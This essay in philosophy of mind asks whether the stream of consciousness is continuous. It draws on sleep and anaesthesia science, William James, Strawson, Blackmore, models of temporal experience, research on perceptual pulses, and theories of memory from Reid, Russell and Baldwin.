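# Is the stream of consciousness continuous? Memory, sleep, anaesthesia and what we can know about past selves

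## What does it mean to say that consciousness is continuous?

Consciousness is continuous if a person's experience runs on without a break. Philosophers of mind and scientists who study sleep and anaesthesia ask whether it does, and what a person can know about this from memory. Most people think they have one conscious life, which runs through the waking day, fades or pauses at night and resumes in the morning.

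A woman turns off the lamp, falls asleep, wakes to daylight and says to her husband, "I slept from eleven to seven." She is telling him that she experienced little between those hours, apart perhaps from a dream or two. Part of her evidence is memory, since she recalls the lamp and the daylight and little or nothing in between. By saying "I", she also assumes that the person who turned off the lamp is the person now talking.

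The times have a different source. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), called a sleeper's judgement of how long she has slept "an inference from sensible signs", which long practice makes easy. The woman infers the eight hours from the light in the room, the stiffness in her neck and the clock, since she did not observe them going by. Even "eleven", the time she fell asleep, is a reconstruction. Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues write in *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep* that people frequently fail to notice that they have fallen asleep. Some sleepers, especially people with insomnia, feel awake while their brain activity shows clear signs of sleep.

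Her remark raises three questions that people often confuse when they discuss continuity. Does waking experience flow without breaks? Does any experience go on throughout sleep or anaesthesia? Is the person who exists afterwards the same one who existed before? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

### Experience, stream and gap

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is any state that there is something it is like to be in. The wording comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", in which he counts a creature as conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism" (quoted in Royle 2024, *Stream of Consciousness*). This definition is broad enough to include a toothache, a dream, or a vague feeling of warmth with no thought attached to it.

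Some writers define consciousness more narrowly, by contrast with sleep. Thompson (2015), in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, quotes the philosopher John Searle's definition, in which consciousness begins when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continues until we fall asleep again, die or go into a coma. Thompson calls the idea that consciousness ceases in dreamless sleep the "default view". *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep* (Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, 2016) argues that the problems with this view begin with the phrase "dreamless sleep". Literally, it means sleep without dreams, and how much that excludes depends on what counts as a dream. For Windt and her colleagues, a dream involves the sense of being present in a world. A sleeper who has one static image, or feels a pressure in her leg with no scene around it, is then not dreaming, but she is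 experiencing something. They consider it an open empirical question whether sleep also contains periods with no experience at all. It is safest to use "dreamless sleep" to mean only sleep without dreams.

A stream of consciousness is a series of experiences that a person feels leading into one another, as the start of a spoken sentence leads into its end. A gap is a period without experience between two periods of experience in the same living human being. James defined "continuous" as "without breach, crack, or division", and could conceive of only two ways a single mind could fail to be continuous. Consciousness might stop completely and return later, or its content might change so abruptly that what followed had no connection with what went before. Only the first would be a gap as defined here.

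Many people credit James with the phrase "stream of consciousness", but it is older. When Garry Wills wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that James had invented it in 1884, a reader wrote in to cite a sentence from Grant Allen's *Physiological Aesthetics* (1877). Waterhouse (2007) then wrote in with an earlier source, *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855), in which the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain describes sensations coming together "in one common stream of consciousness". Writers now commonly trace the phrase to Bain, although Royle has found it in a physiology book by Daniel Oliver from no later than 1840.

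James nonetheless made the metaphor of a stream famous. In his 1890 chapter "The Stream of Thought", he used "thought" for every form of consciousness. He rejected "chain" and "train" as descriptions because consciousness does not appear to itself in jointed pieces. Most readers know the idea by the title of the corresponding chapter in his shorter 1892 textbook, "The Stream of Consciousness".

### Sleep and anaesthesia

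Sleep researchers use recordings of the brain, eyes and muscles to divide sleep into three non-REM stages (N1, N2 and N3) and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. N1 is the transition from waking. It usually lasts several minutes, while the brain waves slow and the muscles relax and sometimes twitch. N2 is light sleep, with brief bursts of faster electrical activity. According to *The Beauty Sleep to Keep a Healthy Liver*, a 2025 medical review, N2 takes up about half the night and N1 about 5%. In N3, which is called deep or slow-wave sleep, the brain waves are large and slow and the sleeper is hard to wake. The longest stretches of N3 come in the first half of the night. REM sleep first arrives about 90 minutes after a person falls asleep. According to *Brain Basics*, a public guide from the US neurology institute NINDS, brain activity in REM sleep is close to that of waking, and the arms and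 legs are temporarily paralysed. The cycle repeats several times, and the REM periods lengthen towards morning. Most dreams, and the most vivid ones, happen in REM sleep, but people can dream in any stage. Researchers score the stages without asking about experience, so a recording that puts the woman in N3 at one in the morning doesn't show whether she was experiencing anything.

General anaesthesia only partly resembles sleep, although anaesthetists and patients often call it "sleep". *Therapeutic Potential of Anesthesiology for Sleep Disorders in the Perioperative Period* (2025) mentions this habit and lists reasons against it. A hard enough shake will wake a sleeper, but an anaesthetised patient wakes only as the drugs clear and has usually lost the cough and gag reflexes that a sleeper keeps. Date, Bashir and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic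 state*, add that anaesthesia lacks the regular alternation of non-REM and REM sleep. Deep anaesthesia often produces burst suppression, in which bursts of high-voltage brain activity alternate with periods of none. The brain's energy use also drops much further than in sleep. Date and colleagues cite scans in which it fell by 54% under general anaesthesia, compared with at most 23% in non-REM sleep.

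They define the anaesthetic state as a reversible, drug-induced unconsciousness that comes with freedom from pain, immobility and amnesia. They list loss of memory as a separate effect from loss of consciousness.

### One person or two

"The same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike and still be two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at noon and hot at one o'clock. The pan has changed, but there is only one pan. The question about the sleeper concerns numerical identity.

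Everyday speech blurs the distinction between numerical and qualitative identity. When people say that a friend is not the same person since her accident, they mean that her character or abilities have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this assumes numerical identity, because the accident can only have changed someone who existed before it. Similarly, if the person who fell asleep was irritable and the person who wakes is cheerful, the difference in mood has no bearing on whether they are numerically the same person.

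Asking what it means for consciousness to be continuous is also different from asking how anyone would find out whether it is. A court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that the accused is the burglar, but having those fingerprints is not what makes him the burglar. He would still be the burglar if he had since lost his fingers. Memory, too, is evidence of who did what. Theories of personal identity disagree about whether it also helps to make someone the same person.

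### How the answers come apart

Even if the woman's waking day is perfectly seamless, she may have been dreaming at three in the morning or may have had no experience at all. Waking life may also contain gaps. People who are awake report a blank 10–15% of the time when researchers interrupt them and ask what was on their minds, according to Boulakis and colleagues, who call this mind blanking. There is no consensus on whether a blank is a moment without experience or a failure to notice or remember an experience. People woken by researchers report some experience after about 85% of awakenings from REM sleep and about 35% of those from non-REM sleep. On these figures, a person could have a brief gap at her desk in the afternoon and be in the middle of an experience twelve hours later. Falling asleep need not break the stream either. Someone who drifts off without noticing may feel no break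 in her thoughts.

People can agree that there was a gap in experience but disagree about whether the person existed during it and whether the same person wakes up. Suppose a patient has no experience of any kind during two hours of surgery. Someone who thinks that a person is a living organism will hold that the patient was on the table throughout, because the organism was. Someone who thinks that a person lasts only as long as her experience does must either deny this or explain how the patient survived the gap.

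Unbroken experience leaves it just as unclear whether the same person still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Charlie who loses all his memories and receives accurate memories, or apparent memories, of the life of Guy Fawkes, the Gunpowder plotter. Is the resulting man Charlie with new memories, or Fawkes brought back to life? If we add that Charlie stays awake throughout, with no gap in his experience, people who were unsure before will probably still be unsure, unless they already hold a theory on which a person lasts because their stream of consciousness is unbroken.

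Breaks in waking experience would not settle the question of identity either. Someone could believe that the waking mind works in rapid, separate pulses and that one woman has them all, much as one drummer plays many separate beats.

Whether consciousness feels continuous is a separate question from whether it is continuous. James thought that the experiences before and after an anaesthetic may seem to join with nothing missing. If he was right, a stream that feels unbroken may still contain a gap.

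### The argument from memory

At seven o'clock the woman cannot inspect the night. She has to rely on episodic memory for her own past experience, which is memory of particular events she lived through rather than of facts or skills. If her husband tells her that she turned off the lamp at eleven, she can remember that as a fact, but remembering the click of the switch under her finger is episodic memory. James illustrated the difference with two men, Peter and Paul, who wake in the same bed. Peter may know correctly what Paul's last drowsy states of mind were, but he can only conceive of them, while he remembers his own with a "warmth and intimacy" that mere conception never has.

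Peter's remembering takes place in the morning, however, and his drowsiness was the night before. Much of the dispute about continuity grows out of that simple fact, by way of a short argument:

1. We reach our past experience only through memory.
2. Remembering is a present state, and not the past experience itself.
3. So any claim about past experience goes beyond what is given.

"Given" here means present in experience now. At seven, the woman has a recollection of a click and a conviction that it happened last night. The argument does not conclude that there was no click. It applies to yesterday's lunch as much as to sleep, and perhaps to the opening notes of a tune by the time the last ones sound. It also covers what she fails to remember. When she tries to recall three in the morning and finds nothing, both the attempt and the failure happen at seven.

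## Does waking experience flow without breaks?

Most people would say that an ordinary waking hour passes without a break in consciousness. James agreed in the limited sense that thought is "sensibly continuous", meaning that it feels continuous to the person who has it. He claimed that after a gap in time, consciousness feels as if it belongs with the consciousness before the gap, as another part of the same self. He also claimed that changes in its quality from one moment to the next are never completely abrupt.

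James distinguished gaps in consciousness that people feel from those they do not. After a night's sleep, a person usually knows that she has been unconscious, but still takes the experiences before and after the gap as hers. Anaesthetics, fainting and epilepsy may leave gaps that nobody feels. James compared these to the blind spot, a small area in which each eye registers nothing. People do not see a hole there because the edges of what they do see appear to meet. He also thought that unfelt gaps might be more common than people suppose, in which case a waking day may contain many of them.

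A clap of thunder seems to cut the stream in two, which would contradict his second claim. James replied that this objection confuses an experience with the thing experienced. The thunder ends the silence, but the listener hears it as interrupting the silence, and it would sound different if it followed more thunder. For James, the change from silence to thunder is part of her consciousness, as a joint in a bamboo is part of the wood.

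James admitted that the stream changes pace, comparing it to a bird's life of "flights and perchings". The perchings are mostly images that we can hold in mind for a while. The flights are quick transitions between them, such as the feeling of "if" or "but" in the middle of a sentence. They are very hard to observe, because anyone who stops one to look at it no longer has it. James likened the attempt to turning up a gas light quickly enough to see how the darkness looks. He used this difficulty to explain why earlier philosophers had overlooked the transitions, but it is also a problem for his own description of them, which relies on introspection.

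### Reports of a broken stream

The British philosopher Galen Strawson examined his own thinking and found no such flow. In *The Sense of the Self*, a 1996 essay in the London Review of Books, he wrote that when he sits alone and thinks, he keeps returning to consciousness from a complete, if momentary, absence of it, "as if consciousness is continually restarting." He suggested that unbroken stretches nearly always last between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. A break can even fall in the middle of a thought, which then resumes. A change of subject is not itself a break, because even a complete change can happen without a pause.

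Strawson thought that most people overlook these breaks, as they overlook their own blinks, because so much stays the same across them. When he works in one room for an hour, for example, he holds the same pen and looks up now and then at the rain on the window. Short-term memory links the experiences on either side of each break, and the steady surroundings make his consciousness seem steady too. He also holds that selves are short-lived, but someone could accept the breaks without accepting that.

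The act of looking may cause the breaks. Strawson answered that this would still be a striking fact about how consciousness seems to the person who has it, and that people sometimes realise their thoughts have been stopping and starting when they had not set out to look. But he conceded that the question is in a sense undecidable, because to settle it a person would have to observe her experience while not observing it.

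In his 2017 book *The Subject of Experience*, Strawson described experience as "a gappy series of eruptions of consciousness out of non-consciousness", but conceded that the gaps are not usually apparent. In a 2020 review, *The Subject of Experience by Galen Strawson*, Meacham remarks that this seems to call Strawson's starting point into question, since he claims to begin from what experience is like. To address this problem, Strawson recommends observing experience more closely, with the help of mindfulness meditation.

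The psychologist Thomas Natsoulas defended James in *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* (2006). He accepted that Strawson had noticed something between his thoughts, but argued that these supposed moments of complete unconsciousness are themselves conscious states. He also suspected that Strawson's intense reflection hides a "phenomenal background" that may be present the whole time a person is awake.

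Natsoulas has a strong point. If Strawson can tell what the interval between two thoughts was like, he was experiencing something during it, so it was not a gap. If he notices only that his thinking has restarted, he is inferring a gap rather than observing one. Waking life may still contain gaps, but Strawson's report can't establish that it does.

Buddhist philosophers reached a similar picture of consciousness more than a thousand years before James. The Abhidharma is systematic Buddhist thought that analyses experience into very brief physical and mental events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, the Sarvāstivāda school treated the moment as the smallest, indivisible unit of time. Its texts disagree about how long a moment lasts, with figures from 0.13 to 13 milliseconds in modern terms. The Theravāda school set no fixed length. Its commentators divided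 each moment of consciousness into three phases, arising, enduring and ceasing, and held that a physical thing lasts for sixteen or seventeen such moments.

Abhidharma moments are discrete, but they need not have gaps between them. In the Theravāda commentaries, each event gives rise to the next as it ends, forming an "uninterrupted, flowing continuum". The moments follow one another so fast that people take them for something extended in time. In Strawson's picture, by contrast, consciousness stops and starts again from nothing. The Buddhist schools themselves puzzled over how events that vanish immediately can add up to continuous experience. Chadha argues in *Time-series of ephemeral impressions* that Buddhists who deny that there are lasting selves have to explain the features of conscious experience without them, and that the doctrine of momentariness makes this harder.

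The Abhidharma case comes partly from philosophical analysis and partly from meditation. In his essay *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?*, the philosopher Evan Thompson raises the worry that training may change experience, so what a practised meditator finds may not have been there before she practised. He answers that laboratory studies of untrained perception also find pulses.

Blackmore (2002), in *There is no stream of consciousness*, rejects an assumption that Strawson and the Abhidharma philosophers share, that there is a fact about what a person was experiencing at each moment. In her example, someone turning the page of a book becomes aware that a clock is striking. It seems to have struck four times already, and the person can count on from there. Blackmore thinks there is no answer to whether the person heard the first three strokes as they happened or only experienced them in retrospect.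 On her view, many processes run in the brain at once, and none of them is either in or out of consciousness. When something prompts the question "Am I conscious now?", the brain puts together a story about what the person was experiencing a moment earlier. These stories, which Blackmore calls "backwards streams", may overlap and need not agree.

She gives evidence from her students too. For years she has asked them to ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as they can. They report that they always seem to be conscious when they ask, but grow less and less sure about the moment before. She also describes experiments on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to what they are looking at. In one, an experimenter stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus to ask for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and the experimenter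 swapped places with one of the men behind the door. Only half the pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else.

The door experiment is evidence against the idea that people carry a detailed picture of the world from moment to moment. It is little evidence for breaks in experience, since a pedestrian who missed the swap may have had a seamless experience of giving directions to somebody. The clock example supports Blackmore better, but she moves too quickly from the difficulty of saying what the reader heard to the conclusion that there was no fact about it. The reader may have heard every stroke without attending to any of them. Blackmore compares looking for the stream to opening a fridge door to see whether the light is always on. The light is on every time the door is opened, so opening it cannot show whether the light was on or off before. She admits that her own way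 of listening, after years of practice, could be an "idiosyncratic delusion".

### Hearing three notes

Philosophers distinguish a succession of experiences from an experience of succession. To hear do, re and mi as a rising tune, a listener needs more than an experience of each note in turn. The philosopher Barry Dainton illustrates this with five people who stand in a row beside a tennis court with their eyes shut. One after another, each opens her eyes for an instant. Five experiences follow one another, but nobody sees the ball move.

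To explain experiences of succession, James borrowed the term "specious present" from a writer he knew as E. R. Clay. It means the short stretch of time that a person seems to experience all at once as now. Strictly, the present has no length, but the specious present is long enough to hold a change. Strawson cites research by Pöppel that puts it at about three seconds. A further question is whether a person also knows the recent past in this way, without memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts the theories into three models.

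On the cinematic or snapshot model, the listener has no specious present, so when mi sounds, she hears only mi. She remembers do and re, and these memories, together with the sequence of brief hearings, make it seem to her that she hears the tune rise. Philippe Chuard, who defends this model, accepts that people seem to perceive change directly and tries to explain why this impression is mistaken. His critics reply that memories are much fainter than what people hear and see, and doubt that adding memories to static sounds could produce the vivid impression of a rising tune.

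On the retentional model, a single momentary state represents a stretch of time. When mi sounds, the listener's state presents mi as happening now, re as just past and do as a little further back. Edmund Husserl called the parts that present the immediate past "retentions" and insisted that they differ from ordinary memories. The model explains how the notes are experienced together, but it raises the question of how things that are present together can seem to come one after another. Many defenders answer that a representation need not resemble what it represents. Just as the word "red" doesn't have to be red, an instantaneous state could represent a sequence that takes two seconds.

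On the extensional model, hearing the tune takes about as long as the tune. The listener's experience of do-then-re has an earlier part and a later part, which she experiences together although they are not simultaneous. If the specious present is only long enough for two notes, re-then-mi is a second experience, which threatens to make her hear re twice. Bertrand Russell, and later John Foster, avoided this repetition by letting the experiences overlap, so that a single hearing of re belongs to both. Re then shares one present with do and another with mi, but no present contains both do and mi. If sharing a present carried over from each pair to the next, everything she had heard since she woke up would be in her current one.

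Dainton develops this version and thinks it explains how consciousness can feel continuous for hours. He treats the togetherness of successive notes as a basic feature of experience and does not try to explain it by anything simpler. Simon Prosser finds that mysterious. He isn't sure what it would be like to experience two things together at different times, unless the earlier one stayed in short-term memory. Hoerl writes in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception* that it is surprisingly hard to say what separates the three models.

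The models would explain an unfelt gap differently. Suppose the listener has no experience at all for a tenth of a second between re and mi. On the retentional model, her state when mi sounds could still present re as just past, so the edges of her experience would meet as James described. On the overlap version of the extensional model, the stream holds together because neighbouring experiences share parts. Experiences on either side of the gap would share none, so something else, perhaps memory, would have to explain why she didn't notice the gap.

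### Smooth and continuous

Andrew Y. Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that the absence of noticed breaks does not show that experience is continuous in the mathematician's sense, with no smallest steps. He calls an experience smooth if its character changes perfectly gradually, as when someone hears a pitch slide upwards, and gappy if its character changes abruptly, as when someone hears C, then F sharp, then A flat. The gaps are missing qualities, such as the pitches between C and F sharp, and the listener is having experiences the whole time.

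Suppose a listener's experience has five successive moments, and pitches are numbered so that nobody could experience a pitch between one number and the next. On one occasion she hears pitches 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On another she hears 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The first series is smooth, while the second is gappy because it skips pitches 3 and 4. Both are discrete, because each consists of five separate moments with nothing in between.

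Lee calls the first series contiguous. An experience is contiguous when neighbouring values in one respect go with neighbouring values in another. Here the respects are time and pitch, and two pitches count as neighbours if they are the same or one step apart. A held note (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is therefore also contiguous, as is a pitch that falls and rises again (3, 2, 1, 2, 3).

Continuity is a stricter condition. Pitch is continuous with respect to time if, for every time *t* and however small a difference in pitch one chooses, there is a period around *t* short enough that the pitch stays within that difference of its value at *t*. Formally, if *f*(*t*) is the pitch that the listener hears at time *t*, then for every *t* and every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that |*f*(*s*) − *f*(*t*)| < ε whenever |*s* − *t*| < δ.

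Lee adds that experienced time must itself be continuous, which he takes to mean infinitely divisible. Otherwise almost any broken series would count as continuous, because a function defined only at isolated points automatically meets the mathematical definition. Someone who saw red at one point in time, green at a second and blue at a third, with no points between them, would have a continuous experience of colour. Under Lee's condition, an experience can't be both contiguous and continuous, except in the trivial case where it has a single value.

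The case for continuity starts from the premises that some experiences are smooth, that smooth experiences are not gappy, and that every experience is either continuous or discrete (Lee sets mixed cases aside). If discrete experiences are also always gappy, then smooth experiences must be continuous. Lee denies that discrete experiences are always gappy. On his account, an experience is gappy when it lacks intermediate values at intermediate places or times. The series of pitches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is discrete but not gappy, because there is no pitch between 1 and 2.

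Lee argues that an experience could be discrete without feeling discrete, because an experience can have a feature without striking the person as having it. A view of a garden might contain exactly 743 different colours, which is a prime number, without striking anyone as having a prime number of colours. People who imagine a discrete experience also tend to picture a screen with large pixels. They can see the jump from one pixel to the next only because they are able to see shades between the two. If they could not experience any shade in between, it is not obvious that they would see a jump.

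Introspection therefore cannot settle whether experience is continuous or contiguous. To notice a gap, a person must be sensitive to whatever would fill it. A contiguous experience has no further values to miss, so a listener who searches her experience of a rising pitch for missing steps will find none, however closely she attends, just as she would if the experience were continuous and contained every intermediate value.

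Lee goes further and argues that introspection may fit the discrete view better. A person can tell apart only a finite number of qualities in any experience. If her experience of a rising pitch is continuous, it contains infinitely many qualities, so she can pick out 0% of them. If it is discrete, it contains a finite number, and she might be able to pick out every one. Lee does not claim that this proves the discrete view. The argument matters most to people who trust introspection, who are often the most convinced that experience is continuous.

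His argument is about the structure of experience while it lasts, not whether it ever stops. But the same example shows when a gap might go unnoticed. Suppose the listener has no experience for an instant between her third moment and her fourth. If the singer holds the note, she hears 3 and then 3 again, and nothing seems missing. If the singer keeps sliding upwards, she may go from 3 to 7, and could notice the jump unless her brain filled it in. Short gaps would be hardest to notice when little was changing, as in Strawson's room with the pen and the rain.

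### Does perception come in pulses?

Experiments might settle the question if introspection cannot. In 2003 the neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch revived the old idea that the brain processes what people see in separate batches, in a review called "Is perception discrete or continuous?" They proposed that brain rhythms might separate the batches. Koch and Giulio Tononi later suggested that each experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds, and that the apparent stream is a series of discrete snapshots.

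One reason to suspect batches is that people misjudge events that are very close together in time. According to Thompson, researchers usually find that people see flashes from two lights as simultaneous if less than about 100 milliseconds separate them. If the interval is slightly longer, people see one light move, and if it is longer still, they see one flash after another. Perhaps flashes seem simultaneous when they fall in the same batch. If so, two flashes the same interval apart should look simultaneous when they fall within one batch and successive when they fall on either side of a boundary.

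The neuroscientist Francisco Varela tested this in 1979, with the sixteen-year-old Thompson as one of his participants. Varela used scalp electrodes to record the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about 8 to 12 cycles a second, and used the wave to trigger the lights. With 47 milliseconds between the flashes, Thompson's judgements were at chance overall. But when the flashes came at the positive peak of the wave, participants almost always saw a light move, and when they came at the negative peak, they saw two simultaneous flashes. Neither Varela nor later researchers have been able to replicate this result reliably.

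Later experiments have found that people are more likely to detect a visual stimulus at some phases of the alpha and theta rhythms than at others. (Theta waves have about 5 to 7 cycles a second.) Thompson concludes that perception is rhythmic, though not strictly discrete. He also suggests that there are gaps between pulses of awareness. The claim about gaps goes beyond the evidence, because someone who misses a flash at the wrong phase may still be seeing the dark room.

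The psychophysicist Michael Herzog and his colleagues make a more elaborate case for discrete perception. Much of it rests on illusions in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. In the colour phi illusion, a red disc flashes in one place and then a green disc flashes in another. People see one disc that moves across and changes colour on the way. They cannot have seen it turn green before the green disc appeared, because they had no way of knowing where the second disc would be or what colour it would be. This is no longer puzzling if conscious perception waits until the brain has processed both flashes.

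In *Time Slices*, Herzog and colleagues (2016) propose that perception has two stages. The brain first analyses colour, shape and motion unconsciously, almost continuously and with fine timing. A conscious percept then occurs at a discrete moment, sometimes hundreds of milliseconds after the event. In experiments, people see two discs as simultaneous when about 40 milliseconds or less separate them. Herzog and colleagues argue that this shows only how finely the unconscious stage can separate events in that task, and not, as some researchers inferred, that a conscious percept lasts at least 40 milliseconds.

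Herzog's group looked for where one batch ends and the next begins in *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019). Observers watched lines spread outwards from the centre of a screen in two streams. Some of the lines had a small break, with the lower half shifted to the left or right. When two shifts came in the same stream, observers could not report them separately and saw only their combined effect. This blending lasted for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the observer. But two shifts that came close together did not blend if they fell in different batches. This is hard to explain if the brain continuously averages over the recent past, because shifts that close together should then blend.

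Fekete and colleagues have criticised the two-stage model. In *Building perception block by block* (2019), Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog reply that a simple window sliding smoothly along with time cannot account for apparent motion and related illusions. Others keep two stages but let the window's length vary. In *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (2022), the length depends on what a person is looking at, and the window stretches when several important stimuli follow one another without a break.

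*Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023) reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy as they looked at images for different lengths of time. In visual areas, the pattern of activity that distinguished one image from another stayed stable for as long as the image was in view, although the overall level of activity changed a great deal. In frontal and parietal areas, the pattern appeared only briefly, when the image came on. The recordings fit either a sustained experience of the image or a brief update at the start, depending on which activity matters for experience.

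So far no one has found a single frame length that fits the evidence. Peter White's 2018 review concluded that discrete frames had not been decisively refuted but faced serious problems. Different experiments gave different durations, and defenders of the idea had not explained what separates one frame from the next or how information passes between them. Dainton offers a different explanation of illusions like colour phi. The brain may take a little time to settle on one version of events before it produces any experience, and that experience could then be continuous.

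Even if the brain processes what people see in batches, their experience need not have gaps. A percept might last until the next one replaces it, just as a station's departures board keeps showing the same information until it updates. Herzog and his colleagues distinguish the timing of processing from the duration of a percept, which leaves room for this possibility. Phillips (2009), in *Experience and Time*, objects to explaining the stream of consciousness as a sum of short, independent slices of experience. If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask what someone was experiencing during a particular hundredth of a second, apart from the longer stretch it belongs to.

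The worry that brain research could show that the stream is an illusion also depends on how one defines a stream. Rashbrook-Cooper (2016), in *The Stream of Consciousness*, criticises philosophers who define it by the absence of gaps. On their definition, evidence of interruptions in the underlying brain processes seems to threaten the stream itself. He instead describes the stream by two features of what experience is like, which he calls phenomenal flow and phenomenal continuity, and explains both with the extensional model. Hearing the note do lead into re takes more than an absence of gaps, and a listener could still hear this if the underlying brain activity came in bursts.

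To establish a real gap, researchers would need to show that she was experiencing nothing at all. A pause in her visual processing would not be enough, since she might still be hearing the tune or feeling the floor under her feet.

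## Does remembering reach the past experience itself?

Suppose the woman who slept from eleven to seven had a toothache the afternoon before. A lower molar began to throb at about three, and at four it hurt so sharply that she dropped a glass. By bedtime the pain had gone. At seven in the morning she remembers the toothache well but feels no pain.

According to the argument from memory, anything she claims about the toothache goes beyond what is given. The short version of the argument leaves out a step. In full, it runs:

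1. A person has access to her past experience only through memory.
2. Remembering is a present state, and not the past experience itself.
3. A present state that is not the past experience does not give access to it.
4. So nobody has access to her past experience.

Premise 3 is the missing step. "Access" could mean having the past experience again, being directly aware of it, or having evidence about it, and the premise is much easier to defend on some of these readings than on others.

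### Having the pain, being aware of it, having evidence of it

If access means having the experience again, the argument succeeds. At seven in the morning, the woman is not having yesterday's pain again. Even if remembering it vividly made her jaw ache, that ache would be a second pain, however closely it resembled the first. Baldwin (2001), in *Russell on Memory*, says there can be no literal return to the past, even though he uses the word "reliving" for the kind of memory that brings back the taste of coffee or a feeling of thirst. Hardly anyone has claimed otherwise, so the argument establishes little on this reading of "access".

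Being directly aware of a past pain is different from having it. On this view, when the woman remembers the toothache, she is aware of the pain itself and doesn't infer it from something else. She does the remembering at seven, but its object is the pain she felt at four the previous afternoon. Premise 3 depends on the undefended assumption that a present act cannot have a past object in this way. Philosophers of memory disagree about whether it can.

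If access means having evidence, premise 3 is false as it stands. The woman's gum is swollen at seven. The swelling is a present state and is not the pain, but a dentist would reasonably take it as evidence that the tooth hurt yesterday. Her memory is also a present state, and it could be evidence too. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, such as that evidence must guarantee what it is evidence for, or that a memory is not evidence until someone has checked it without relying on memory. Whether memory beliefs are justified is a separate question that the argument from memory does not answer.

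### Is the object of memory the pain or an image of it?

In his 1785 essay *Memory*, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that memory gives people "immediate knowledge of things past". He was attacking the theory that a person remembers something past by contemplating a present idea, or image, of it. The blog ombhurbhuva (2012) quotes a passage about remembering a smell from his earlier *Inquiry into the Human Mind*. Reid writes there that philosophers tell him the immediate object of his memory "is not the past sensation, but an idea of it". He thought the immediate object was the past sensation itself.

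Reid also attacked an older theory that objects leave impressions which remain after the objects have gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he objected that if these impressions cause perception, a person who still has them should go on perceiving the object rather than remember it. By the same reasoning, the woman's tooth should still hurt. Reid offered no mechanism of his own, and called sensation, memory and imagination "simple and original, and therefore inexplicable acts of the mind".

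According to Reid, people recall events they once experienced, not their experiences of those events. So when the woman remembers the glass breaking, she is aware of the glass and not of her seeing it. A toothache doesn't fit this distinction well, because the event is itself an experience. If Reid is right about the smell, she can be directly aware of the past pain, but it doesn't follow that she is also directly aware of how the breaking glass looked to her.

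Bertrand Russell defended a similar view in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He called direct awareness of a thing "acquaintance", and thought that people could be acquainted in memory with past colours and sounds and with their own past thoughts and feelings. In his view, the remembered thing comes before the mind as past. He argued that without such acquaintance nobody could understand the word "past", any more than someone born blind could understand the word "light".

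False memories were a problem for Russell's view that we can be directly acquainted with the past. George IV, for example, came to believe that he had fought at Waterloo. Russell replied that the king was acquainted only with something he had wrongly connected with the battle, such as his own repeated assertions that he had been there. But Russell also thought that ordinary memories shade gradually from certainty into doubt, and Baldwin finds that he never explained how a direct relation to the past could allow for this. In a manuscript of 1913, Russell restricted acquaintance with the past to cases that could not go wrong and suggested that it reached back about thirty seconds, which excluded yesterday's toothache. By 1921 he had given up the idea of acquaintance with the past altogether.

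To explain how someone could be directly aware of something that no longer exists, Baldwin compares memory with seeing a supernova that exploded thousands of years ago. The astronomer sees into the past because light from the explosion is reaching her eye now. The comparison is imperfect, since her visual experience and the explosion are separate events, while Russell seems to have meant that the past thing is part of the act of remembering. Baldwin therefore suggests a weaker reading. When a man remembers the bitter taste of his breakfast coffee, his memory presents the bitterness, and he can't describe what he remembers in any other way. He doesn't infer the bitterness from a present image. On this reading, he could still have been in the same state if there had been no coffee.

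On Baldwin's reading, premise 2 can be true and the woman can still be directly aware of her toothache, in the sense that she doesn't infer it. But this kind of directness doesn't guarantee that the toothache happened, since someone who falsely seemed to remember one might also find that a pain came to mind without inference. Those who think memory is direct in a stronger sense, so that it could not exist without the past thing, now often call themselves relationists. Noordhof's *Relationism about memory* defends the alternative view that memory represents the past.

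A memory may also present an event differently from the original experience. The woman may remember dropping the glass but picture herself from across the kitchen, where she never stood. Debus, in *Perspectives on the Past*, rejects the claim that every such memory gets its spatial viewpoint from the person's present awareness of her original viewpoint. If Debus is right, the woman could be correct about what happened even though her memory misrepresents how the kitchen looked to her.

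### Present states with past causes

Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) replaced acquaintance with a theory that treats a memory as an image together with a feeling of belief. The feeling, which he called "remembering" or "recollecting", provides the reference to the past. A person distinguishes the image from the event, and realises that the image "means" the event, only on later reflection. At seven, then, the woman has an image of a throbbing molar and a feeling that it really happened.

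Russell saw that nobody can directly compare the image with the original. He thought people trust some images more than others because those images feel familiar. The problem is especially hard with a toothache, because a painless image is supposed to be a copy of a pain, and it is not obvious what the two have in common. Baldwin suggests reading Russell's images as mental representations that get their meaning from their causes and effects. On this reading the difficulty disappears, because a representation of pain need not hurt.

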